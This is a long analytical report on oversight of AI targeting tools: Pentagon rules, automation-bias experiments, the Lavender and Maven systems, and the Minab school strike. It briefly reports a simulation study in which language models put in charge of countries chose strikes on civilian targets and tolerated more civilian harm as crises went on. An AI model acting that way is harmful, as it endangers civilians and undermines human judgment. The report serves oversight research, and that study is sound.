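The Pentagon's rules for programmers are stricter in some respects than its published rules on targeting software. The Department of War's Instruction 8430.01 (September 2026) treats AI-written code as unverified and requires human approval of safety-critical changes. All AI-written code must also undergo the same review and security testing as code written by people, or similarly rigorous checks. Developers remain fully accountable for the result, and Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to mean that staff could be held responsible if things go badly.

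Suppose a language model rewrites a targeting program's code for converting map coordinates. If an error could send a weapon to the wrong street, that function is safety-critical, so a person must check the new version for logical errors and subtle bugs before it is used. If the same model then writes that a warehouse "is very likely a rocket store", no published Pentagon rule classifies that sentence as unverified input, although the commander must still verify the target.

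Programmers at a Navy weapons center in Dahlgren, Virginia, reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production, a software manager said in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. This is one manager's estimate, and a high rejection rate may only mean that the model writes bad code. The Pentagon has published no such figure for target nominations. Code is also easier to check than a target nomination, because a programmer can run it repeatedly without hurting anyone.

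The section on AI-written code also requires Pentagon components to define measurable performance benchmarks for "each AI-enabled capability", verify the results before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. Read literally, this covers software that nominates targets, although a lawyer could argue that the section's title, "AI in Software Development", limits the requirement to software development. The paragraph sets no minimum accuracy, so each component could choose an easy benchmark.

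### Military targeting beside the civil rules

The table compares American military targeting with the systems described above. "Civil-agency AI" means high-impact uses under M-25-21.

| System | Testing before use | Review of single cases | Appeal | Incident reporting | Outside inspection | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation (EU) | Company's choice | None | Opt-out from marketing | None for a bad suggestion | Yearly audit of the largest platforms | None in practice |
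| Credit decision (EU) | Lender tests the model | Often only on request | Yes | None for a wrong refusal | Bank and privacy regulators | Claims for breaches of the GDPR |
| Medical device (US) | FDA review, strictest for class III | Usually a doctor | Second opinion | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions | FDA | Lawsuits, limited for class III |
| Aircraft software (US) | FAA certification | Pilots can override some systems | None | Specified failures | FAA and crash investigators | Airline pays, up to a limit without fault |
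| Civil-agency AI (US) | Agency tests and assesses | Suitable human oversight | When appropriate | Waivers reported, but no set duty for failures | Budget office can ask for records | No new right |
| Military targeting (US) | Pentagon tests | Commander must take feasible steps to verify | None before a strike | Internal inquiries, with no known public duty to report AI errors | Congress and inspectors general, but no regulator | Discretionary payments |

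On paper, the military has the strictest duty for a single decision, because no other standard in the table requires someone to take every feasible precaution to verify a case before acting on it. A European lender, for example, can refuse a thousand applicants automatically and review only those who complain. But the military duty doesn't set a number of reviewers or sources, so the EU's two-person rule for face matches is stricter on that point.

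How weak outside checking of military AI looks depends on the comparison. It is much weaker than checking by the FDA and the FAA, which can keep a product off the market. The Pentagon has an operational testing office that reports to Congress, and a Department of Defense manual covers testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But the office is part of the Pentagon, and Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. The gap with civil agencies is smaller, because the independent reviewer under M-25-21 also works for the agency that wants to use the software.

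Redress is the weakest part of the military system. American law on foreign claims excludes damage from combat, and contractors often have immunity. A victim's family may receive a payment, but only if a commander chooses to offer one.

### Why governments exempt the military

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The EU's stated reason for this exclusion is mainly legal. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* cites the treaty provision that leaves national security to the member states and describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for defense. International law binds the commander who approves a strike, but no treaty sets testing standards for the software that recommended it, so the exclusion leaves testing to each country's own policy.

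The boundary is also unclear. Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which covers ordinary policing. A company might sell the same vision model to an army and a border police force. The police version could need Article 14's oversight tools even if the army's didn't, and the army could then ask for the same tools at little extra cost.

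The practical case for exempting military AI from civilian standards starts with secrecy. If a regulator published how often a model fails to recognize a launcher under a certain kind of net, the enemy would use that net. This is a good reason to restrict who sees the test results, but inspectors with security clearances could still review them. A secret American court has reviewed applications for intelligence surveillance since 1978, and since 2015 it has had a panel of outside lawyers who can argue against the government's position. A force could likewise assign an officer outside the targeting team to argue that a proposed target, such as a warehouse, is civilian, at least when the target is a fixed building and there is time to hear the argument.

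An adaptive enemy is a stronger reason for military standards to differ from civil ones. Aircraft certification can take years, and no one alters runways to confuse the autopilot. An army that waited years for permission to retrain its model would be using one trained on decoys the enemy had since replaced. But banks also face criminals who change their methods, and regulators still supervise them. OMB lists deliberate manipulation of AI among the factors that increase its risks. If the enemy adapts every month, testers need to repeat their tests about as often. A plan for changes approved in advance, like the FDA's, would let engineers retrain a model without waiting for a new review each time.

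Armed forces can also argue that command discipline serves the same purpose as a regulator. A commander can relieve an officer the same day, and a court-martial can send one to prison, while a loan officer who wrongly refuses an applicant risks little more than a reprimand. But this discipline applies to the people who use the software, not to the company that built the model, and it works only if someone discovers the mistake. The investigators may also belong to the command that chose the target. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because crash investigators might have to criticize the department's regulators.

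## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A military that relies on a person to approve strikes needs to know how often that person notices the software's mistakes. No military appears to have published the direct measure, which is how many false nominations its working targeting officers reject. The available evidence comes from a few experiments, two well-investigated accidents from 2003, and reporting from Gaza, Somalia, Syria and Iraq.

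### The West Point experiment

In the experiment closest to a military setting, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger, who had attended university. They tested for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

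Each participant used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants did five practice rounds and then ten timed ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft obscured. They gave a first answer, received advice in most rounds, and could then keep their answer or switch. The screen attributed the advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. Half of the advice was wrong, at random.

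The researchers focused on the five easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Those totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, which would make both rates too low. Using only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3%). The gap is unlikely to be chance.

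The result on algorithm aversion is much less clear. The researchers report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. But the cadet figure seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. The researchers defined following advice as switching answers, so a cadet who was right from the start and received matching advice would count as having rejected it. If they counted this way, real aversion was well below 44%.

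Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a machine or a person. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who hears that a targeting platform has passed rigorous tests will probably rely on it more as well, even if nobody tested it on the kind of terrain now on the screen.

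The 8.3% does not mean that officers would catch about 92% of a targeting system's errors. The cadets formed their own view before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting officer often sees the software's label first. The cadets could also check the advice against the picture, but a picture of a warehouse doesn't show what it is used for. Half of the advice they received was wrong, so they had good reason to stay alert. If only one nomination in 50 is wrong, a reviewer may work a whole morning without seeing an error.

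People get worse at noticing things as those things become rarer. In a 2005 experiment with simulated baggage X-rays, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people missed about 7% of the tools they were looking for when half the bags contained one, but about 30% when one bag in a hundred did. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So when software improves and makes fewer errors, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

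The comparison between the two groups has weaknesses too. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after language models had become common. In the practice rounds, the public got 52% right, about the same as guessing, and the cadets got 77%. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to stick with their own answer, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a reasonable response to not knowing. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this, because each person's score comes from just five rounds. The experiment also couldn't measure false negatives, where a reviewer overlooks a target because the software didn't flag it.

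Cadets aren't serving targeting officers either, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether those officers or intelligence analysts catch a model's errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in the US military by Paul Lushenko, but it was about which kinds of AI its participants would trust.

### An earlier experiment in nine countries

The public sample came from an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024, which gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia. People with almost no background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those with the most.

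A short introductory course could therefore move a skeptical beginner into the group that trusts the software too much. Many of the Maven Smart System's newer users presumably have a similarly slight knowledge of AI. But the top end of the curve is based on few people with real technical knowledge, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

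### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, 2003, a battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men aboard. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. On April 2, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the software had classified as a ballistic missile.

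A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. Their training had emphasized quick reactions and trust in the system, and hadn't prepared them to recognize false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado also hadn't answered an electronic request to identify itself. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

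In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticized how the Army operated the Patriot. The system was largely automatic and its operators learned to trust the software, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles, and the board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, even software that mislabeled one aircraft in 1,000 would raise four false alarms for every real missile.

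Two accidents can't establish how often crews make mistakes, because there is no count of the false tracks that other crews correctly ignored. But they do suggest that the power to veto an attack is of little use when a crew can't check what the system reports. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire, but they had no information that contradicted the screen and little time to look for any.

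### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claims about careless review come from Gaza, where the Israeli military has used two systems to find targets. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender flags people, and at one point it linked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

The claims about Lavender rest mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke in 2024 to the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared the testimony with the Guardian. One officer said he would "invest 20 seconds for each target", dozens of times a day, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the military checked a sample of Lavender's output, found it 90% accurate, and then approved sweeping use of the system to recommend targets.

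If the sample's error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were on it by mistake. The sample tested whether a man was linked to an armed group, not whether he took part in fighting. The 10% also leaves out relatives and neighbors who died in strikes on men Lavender had classified correctly.

Some officers said the 20 seconds served mainly to confirm that the target was a man. A reviewer doing that would notice if a woman was using a suspect's phone, but not if the software had mistaken a male civilian for a fighter.

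Time pressure seems to have been only part of the problem, judging by the officer's own numbers. Even 100 targets at 20 seconds each would take about 33 minutes, so unless other duties filled his day, he could have spent longer on each one. Another officer defended the speed by saying that it wasn't worth investing time in a junior militant, and that people accepted the AI's margin of error. On this account, the reviewers knew the machine made mistakes, and the military had decided to tolerate them.

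The Israeli military rejected the account. It said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Such a rule could exist even if some officers spent only 20 seconds on a review. But the two sides disagree about what Lavender does, and the military hasn't published the sample or any record of review times that would settle the matter.

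Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the reports of strike decisions within seconds were likely incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted. A footnote that relies on one newspaper article isn't enough to dismiss what the officers described, but its point about commanders is consistent with what the officer who defended the margin of error said. The six accounts are fairly good evidence that some review was perfunctory early in the war, but weak evidence of how common this was or what happened later.

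There is less evidence about review of the Gospel's output. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until early 2023, said that the system produced 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, compared with about 50 per year previously, and that Israel attacked half of them. He didn't explain what happened to the rest, so his figures can't be used to work out how often reviewers rejected a target. A report on that war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, an American research group, identified a flaw in the system's training data. Analysts had discarded intelligence on sites that they judged not to be targets, so the Gospel had examples of targets but none of places that only looked like targets.

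In 2026, Haaretz obtained internal documents about another Israeli system, Server in the Sky. It runs on drones, classifies what their cameras record, and selects what to send to commanders and troops. If software filters the video before anyone on the ground watches it, a reviewer there can catch a wrong label but may never see what the software left out.

### How accurate is Maven?

According to US military figures published by Bloomberg in 2024, human analysts correctly identified objects such as tanks about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions such as snow.

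These figures cover recognition of an object in a picture, the easiest judgment in the targeting sequence. They don't show how often the software or the analysts would correctly identify a building's purpose. A single percentage also combines different errors. A model may miss 40 of 100 tanks or label 40 tractors as tanks, and only the second error puts tractors at risk of attack.

The figures can still show why it matters whether analysts only check Maven's findings or also search for themselves. Suppose the figures are detection rates, and that people and software make unrelated mistakes. If 100 tanks are in the area and analysts look only at the 60 that Maven flags, they will confirm about 50 (84% of 60). If analysts and software search separately and the force follows up anything that either finds, they will find about 94 in total.

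The comparison is old by the standards of computer vision, and no newer public one seems to exist. Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven gives earlier figures for the first models, which detected fewer than 30% of objects in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. Today's models are presumably much better, but the introduction to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) still lists AI's real performance on the battlefield among the questions whose answers are largely hidden from the public.

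### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

If review worked well, we would hope to see fewer civilians killed. Shabibi (2026) looked for an effect in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The investigation, *Maven's dawn*, was a joint project of Airwars and The Intercept, an American news site.

Airwars counted alleged American strikes and reported civilian deaths for the two years on each side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts:

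| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. Before Maven, there were about 0.39 deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before. The other 19 deaths came from a rise in deaths per strike, to about 0.52.

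That rise could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and a little over one in five of 153 is about 32. If the true risk had stayed the same, random variation would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four. The increase in the number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance, but Maven may not have caused it.

The rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. In 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement that commanders be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The War Horse, a military news site, reports that the Obama administration had already loosened the rules in 2016 by allowing strikes to protect American and African troops. Both changes fall within the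 two years that count as "before Maven", so the rules varied even within that period.

An investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism also linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorize a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept, as Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports. The investigation reviewed 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries from 2007 to May 2025. But it used Airwars data too, so any mistakes in those data affect both findings.

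The number of deaths is disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as of February 2020, the US command for Africa accepted responsibility for only two civilian casualties in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The command's figures at the time would show no deaths before Maven and two after. Airwars thought the real toll could be as much as 6,800% higher than the command claimed.

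A before-and-after comparison can show the effect of a new tool if little else changes. To separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with strikes on similar targets, under the same rules, that didn't. The Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used it, and the investigation acknowledges that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". The investigation also finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a fair reply to Palantir's statement that the technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the same data provide no good evidence that Maven increased harm.

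Individual strikes are hard to interpret for similar reasons. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, told NPR, the American public broadcaster, that he and the two friends who died were farm laborers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it under the pressure of a raid.

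Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, credited Maven with helping to identify the targets of American strikes in Iraq in February 2024. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command later said it "did not know" what part AI had played in the strikes, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). Without knowing which strikes used AI, the command can't work out how often reviewers caught its errors.

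### How many minutes does each target get?

In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. A team of 20 reviewers, about the size of the Army corps targeting cell that tested the platform, would have had just under 29 minutes of one person's time for each target if everyone had worked all 24 hours. With 12-hour shifts, they would have had about 14 minutes. If two people also had to verify each target separately, each would have had about seven minutes.

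It isn't known how many people reviewed those targets, and they may have started weeks before the war. But the calculation shows how much review a given staff can do. For the invented warehouse from earlier sections, a reviewer might need 4 minutes to read the file, 5 to find the original report behind the database entry, 10 to have a second linguist listen to the driver's call, and 8 to look through recent pictures for civilians. Those 27 minutes barely fit into the round-the-clock schedule. With 12-hour shifts, the reviewer would have to drop about half the work, probably starting with the second linguist's check.

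A force can also let the number of reviewers limit the number of targets. Twenty people on 12-hour shifts who spend 45 minutes on each target can review 320 a day, which is slightly below the average pace of the Iran war. If commanders want 1,000 a day with the same time spent on each, they need about 63 reviewers.

### What makes review effective

More time helps only if reviewers can check the output against evidence the software didn't use, such as a new picture or information from someone who knows the neighborhood. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, which found that the best remedies push people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. So a confident paragraph about why the software ranked the warehouse highly may do more harm than good.

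An easy improvement would be to copy the order of events at West Point. The reviewer would see the pictures and messages first, give a judgment, and only then see the software's answer. This takes longer, but a force could do it for a random tenth of nominations, and more often when civilians are likely to be nearby. Any disagreement between the reviewer and the software would be a reason to check the nomination again.

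Training should include the software's actual failures. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to react quickly, but nobody had prepared them for a false alarm. Reviewers of warehouse nominations should practice on grain stores that the model has mistaken for rocket stores, in terrain similar to where they will work. The nine-country results also suggest testing people after training, since confidence may rise faster than skill.

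Reviewers also need the authority to refuse without damaging their careers. The Israeli officers described pressure to produce more targets, and a junior officer will find it hard to reject nominations that a commander is waiting for. Supervisors can check the record of refusals. If 2% of nominations are wrong and a reviewer has approved 500 in a row, the chance that all 500 were genuine is about 1 in 24,000. Either the software is much more accurate than assumed or the reviewer isn't catching its mistakes.

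The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch would be to seed the queue with false nominations and count how many they reject. Airports already do something similar when they project pictures of guns onto X-ray images of luggage. If a tester seeds 100 false nominations and reviewers reject 60, the catch rate is about 60%, give or take 10 points. Suppose the same reviewers also reject 12 of the machine's own 1,000 nominations as misidentified. If they were right about all 12, and if the machine's errors are about as hard to spot as the seeded ones, then the machine made about 20 errors and the reviewers missed about 8.

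Seeding is dangerous because a false nomination that gets through could lead to a real strike. Testers would have to use a separate copy of the system or block anyone from assigning a weapon to a seeded target. At about 14 minutes each, 100 seeded nominations take about 24 hours of reviewers' work, which is hard to spare on the first day of a war but manageable in the months before it. Making the fakes realistic is harder. If they are easy to spot, the force will overestimate how good its reviewers are.

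### People also make mistakes without AI

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that people bombed the wrong buildings long before targeting models existed. In the 2024 figures, the analysts were wrong about one time in six. People also sometimes overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the plane climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending toward them.

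AI-assisted targeting should be compared with what the same officers would do without it. It may well make fewer mistakes per target, although nobody has published the data. But it also makes many more targets possible, ten times as many in the Iran war by CSIS's account. If a slower process misidentifies 4% of 100 targets a day and a faster one misidentifies 2% of 1,000, the faster one hits 20 wrong buildings a day instead of 4. Whether the extra mistakes are acceptable depends on how much the 900 additional strikes achieve.

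AI could also check the work of people or of another model. Suppose a second program, trained on different data, looks for signs of civilian use and flags 80% of the misidentified nominations and 5% of the genuine ones. In a list of 1,000 nominations with 20 errors, it would flag 65, including 16 of the errors. Twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts would have about 14 minutes per nomination if they divided their time evenly. Spending two hours on each flagged nomination would be a much better use of their time, and would still leave about seven minutes for each of the others.

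The checker would need testing too, especially if it is a language model. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put three models in charge of countries in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Google's Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on. Newer models have replaced all three, and choosing a strike is a different task from criticizing one. But the large difference between the models suggests that a force should test any model it plans to use as a checker, and retest it after each update.

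It would be safer to let the checker raise objections than give approvals. A mistaken objection wastes two hours of a reviewer's time, while a mistaken approval may persuade the reviewer to stop looking. Even then, reviewers may come to treat the absence of a flag as a sign that a nomination is correct. The West Point experiment wasn't designed to measure this effect. In the example, four of the 20 errors are among the 935 nominations without a flag, where reviewers have only seven minutes to find them.

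## Why did review fail before the Minab school strike?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school was a fixed building on a list of planned targets, the kind of target that allows the most time for review. Over the previous decade, the US military had several chances to notice that the site was no longer a naval facility. One analyst noticed changes there in 2019, but the strike still went ahead.

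Most of what the public knows about the review comes from unnamed people. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, ordered an investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. They submitted their findings in April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report from June. In September, officials directly involved in the investigation gave Bloomberg more details, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published the findings, and the officials said they could share only some of them.

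### How many people died

Counts of the dead range from about 150 to nearly 200. A UN fact-finding mission counted more than 150, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) gives the mission's total for two American strikes as at least 178. Of those people, 22 died in another town, Lamerd, so the mission's minimum for Minab is probably 156. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

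Iranian counts are higher. ProPublica reported that health officials put the toll above 165, with nearly 100 wounded. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). State media counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. In June, Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children, but in September it reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. Apart from state media's figure, the counts of children are close, so much of the disagreement is about adults.

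### From naval base to school

The school building once belonged to a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that the watchtowers also came down in this period, three public entrances opened, and the walls became blue and pink. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch, play markings and rows where pupils lined up for assembly.

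An analyst could have found the school without satellite imagery. It had been visible online for years and appeared in open mapping data. Reuters also found it in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor.

The mistake is partly excusable. An Associated Press assessment carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school lay inside the same walled compound as the base. In a single overhead image, a fenced corner of that compound might still look military, and a soccer field could be for soldiers. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, but they were still protected as civilians. Because the base next door was a lawful target, reviewers had to decide separately whether the school building was one.

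### The 2019 note and the unlinked database

In 2019 an intelligence analyst looking at possible future targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the US develops targets, and commanders never received the remark. Reviewers looked at the same building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

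These later reviews are harder to explain than the lost note. The missing link explains why commanders didn't see the remark, but the later reviewers were examining the building itself, presumably with pictures. They may have been checking something else, such as coordinates, or lacked permission to edit the database. The reason isn't clear from the officials' published accounts. It is also unclear how explicit the 2019 remark was. The people who described it to Bloomberg said it concerned changes at the site, so it may not have included the fact that the building had become a school.

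The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were already 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies.

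Staffing had also suffered, and even a better database would have needed people to correct it. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first ran Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. He said he could barely find people for the work as early as 2017.

### The days before the war

Central Command officers created the strike coordinates from the outdated DIA data, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch. They, too, could have checked the entry against a recent image. Just Security points out that under American targeting doctrine, officers should review intelligence from all sources and not simply accept a database label.

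The doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started vetting this target.

Albergotti writes that reviewers normally recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they ask for a closer examination with computer vision, which can compare new and old images pixel by pixel. The military experts he interviewed didn't know whether anyone had asked for this in Minab. Because reviewers request the comparison only when they already have doubts, the procedure can miss errors they don't suspect.

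Commanders may have had such a reason. CNN reported in July that warnings in the Pentagon's systems marked some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. According to SAN, two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the school strike. If they are right, the school's record probably carried a warning, although SAN's detailed account refers only to "some" records. American officials neither confirmed nor denied CNN's report.

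The review was rushed because the opening attack was so large. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault that would paralyze Iran's military before it could respond, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Intercept (2026) reported that Airwars found the first days involved far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign. According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, leaving the military only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

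Staff had previously needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and match them to the aims of an operation. Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The officials' account suggests that staff didn't spend the time saved on checking the buildings, because the order for a huge first strike left less time to finalize targets.

Investigators found that confidence in the school's military classification stayed high at every stage, according to The New Indian Express, as one would expect if everyone was reading the same database entry or a copy of it. Just Security notes that military lawyers work throughout the targeting process. Their review would not have helped much, though, because lawyers who start from a wrong DIA label will reach the wrong conclusion.

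Civilian-harm teams map where civilians live and work, and they help compile no-strike lists that include schools (Michigan Public, 2026). Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and no one from the team reviewed the site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. The team's review had been routine in recent years but was not mandatory. The officials didn't know whether it would have raised doubts about the site, but someone whose job was to map the surrounding civilian buildings would have had a fair chance of finding the school, which was in business listings.

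### The morning of the strike

The last chance to review the target came on the day of the strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that the provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Between 170 and 264 pupils were at school. A drone overhead might have shown children arriving that morning, but it is unclear whether Central Command had a live view of the site.

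The officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds, but Just Security's earlier analysis put the number at three. According to that analysis, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion and called their parents before the second missile hit the room.

The duty to cancel an attack applied between impacts as well as before the first. Just Security asks whether anyone looked at the result of the first strike before the next missile arrived, or whether the crew had programmed all the missiles in advance. If the crew launched them close together, there was probably no time to reassess, and the check had to come before launch.

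### Human error or too much trust in Maven

In March, Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and others familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign, blamed human error. In their view, analysts had missed changes in satellite pictures and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti added that AI "would not be likely to make" this error, because it can take in far more information than the current human-led process.

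Every later account supports the first part of this explanation, tracing the mistake to a label that people assigned years earlier and failed to correct. The claim about AI is much weaker, because Central Command had AI in Maven and the site still became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Albergotti's own account helps explain why, since he writes that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets and less for fixed ones it has already identified. Software might have spotted the school if someone had set it to look for schools, but nobody seems to have done so.

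The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September also blamed the old intelligence, along with excessive reliance on Maven. Some Central Command staff expected the platform to flag stale or inconsistent information about potential targets, though the officials didn't know why. Staff apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, although the platform may not have been checking the record's age. This differs from the automation bias in the West Point experiment, where participants accepted wrong advice.

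If CNN is right that the databases already warned that some records were old, commanders may have overridden warnings that appeared in Maven, which would be mainly a failure of command. Alternatively, Maven may have imported the record without its warning, so that some staff saw no sign that it was old. That would be mainly a failure in how engineers connected the systems. Investigators would need the audit trail to determine which happened.

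Neither version involves a machine that chose to bomb a school. Just Security reported that officials thought an AI targeting tool was unlikely to have caused the original error, and all later reporting is consistent with that. But Just Security also warned that software could make an old label look like a new analytical result. This is plausible in Minab, because the site went into Maven as an entry in an old database and came out as a recommended target. A busy reviewer could easily assume that someone had checked it in between.

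### Palantir's disclaimer and its later tool

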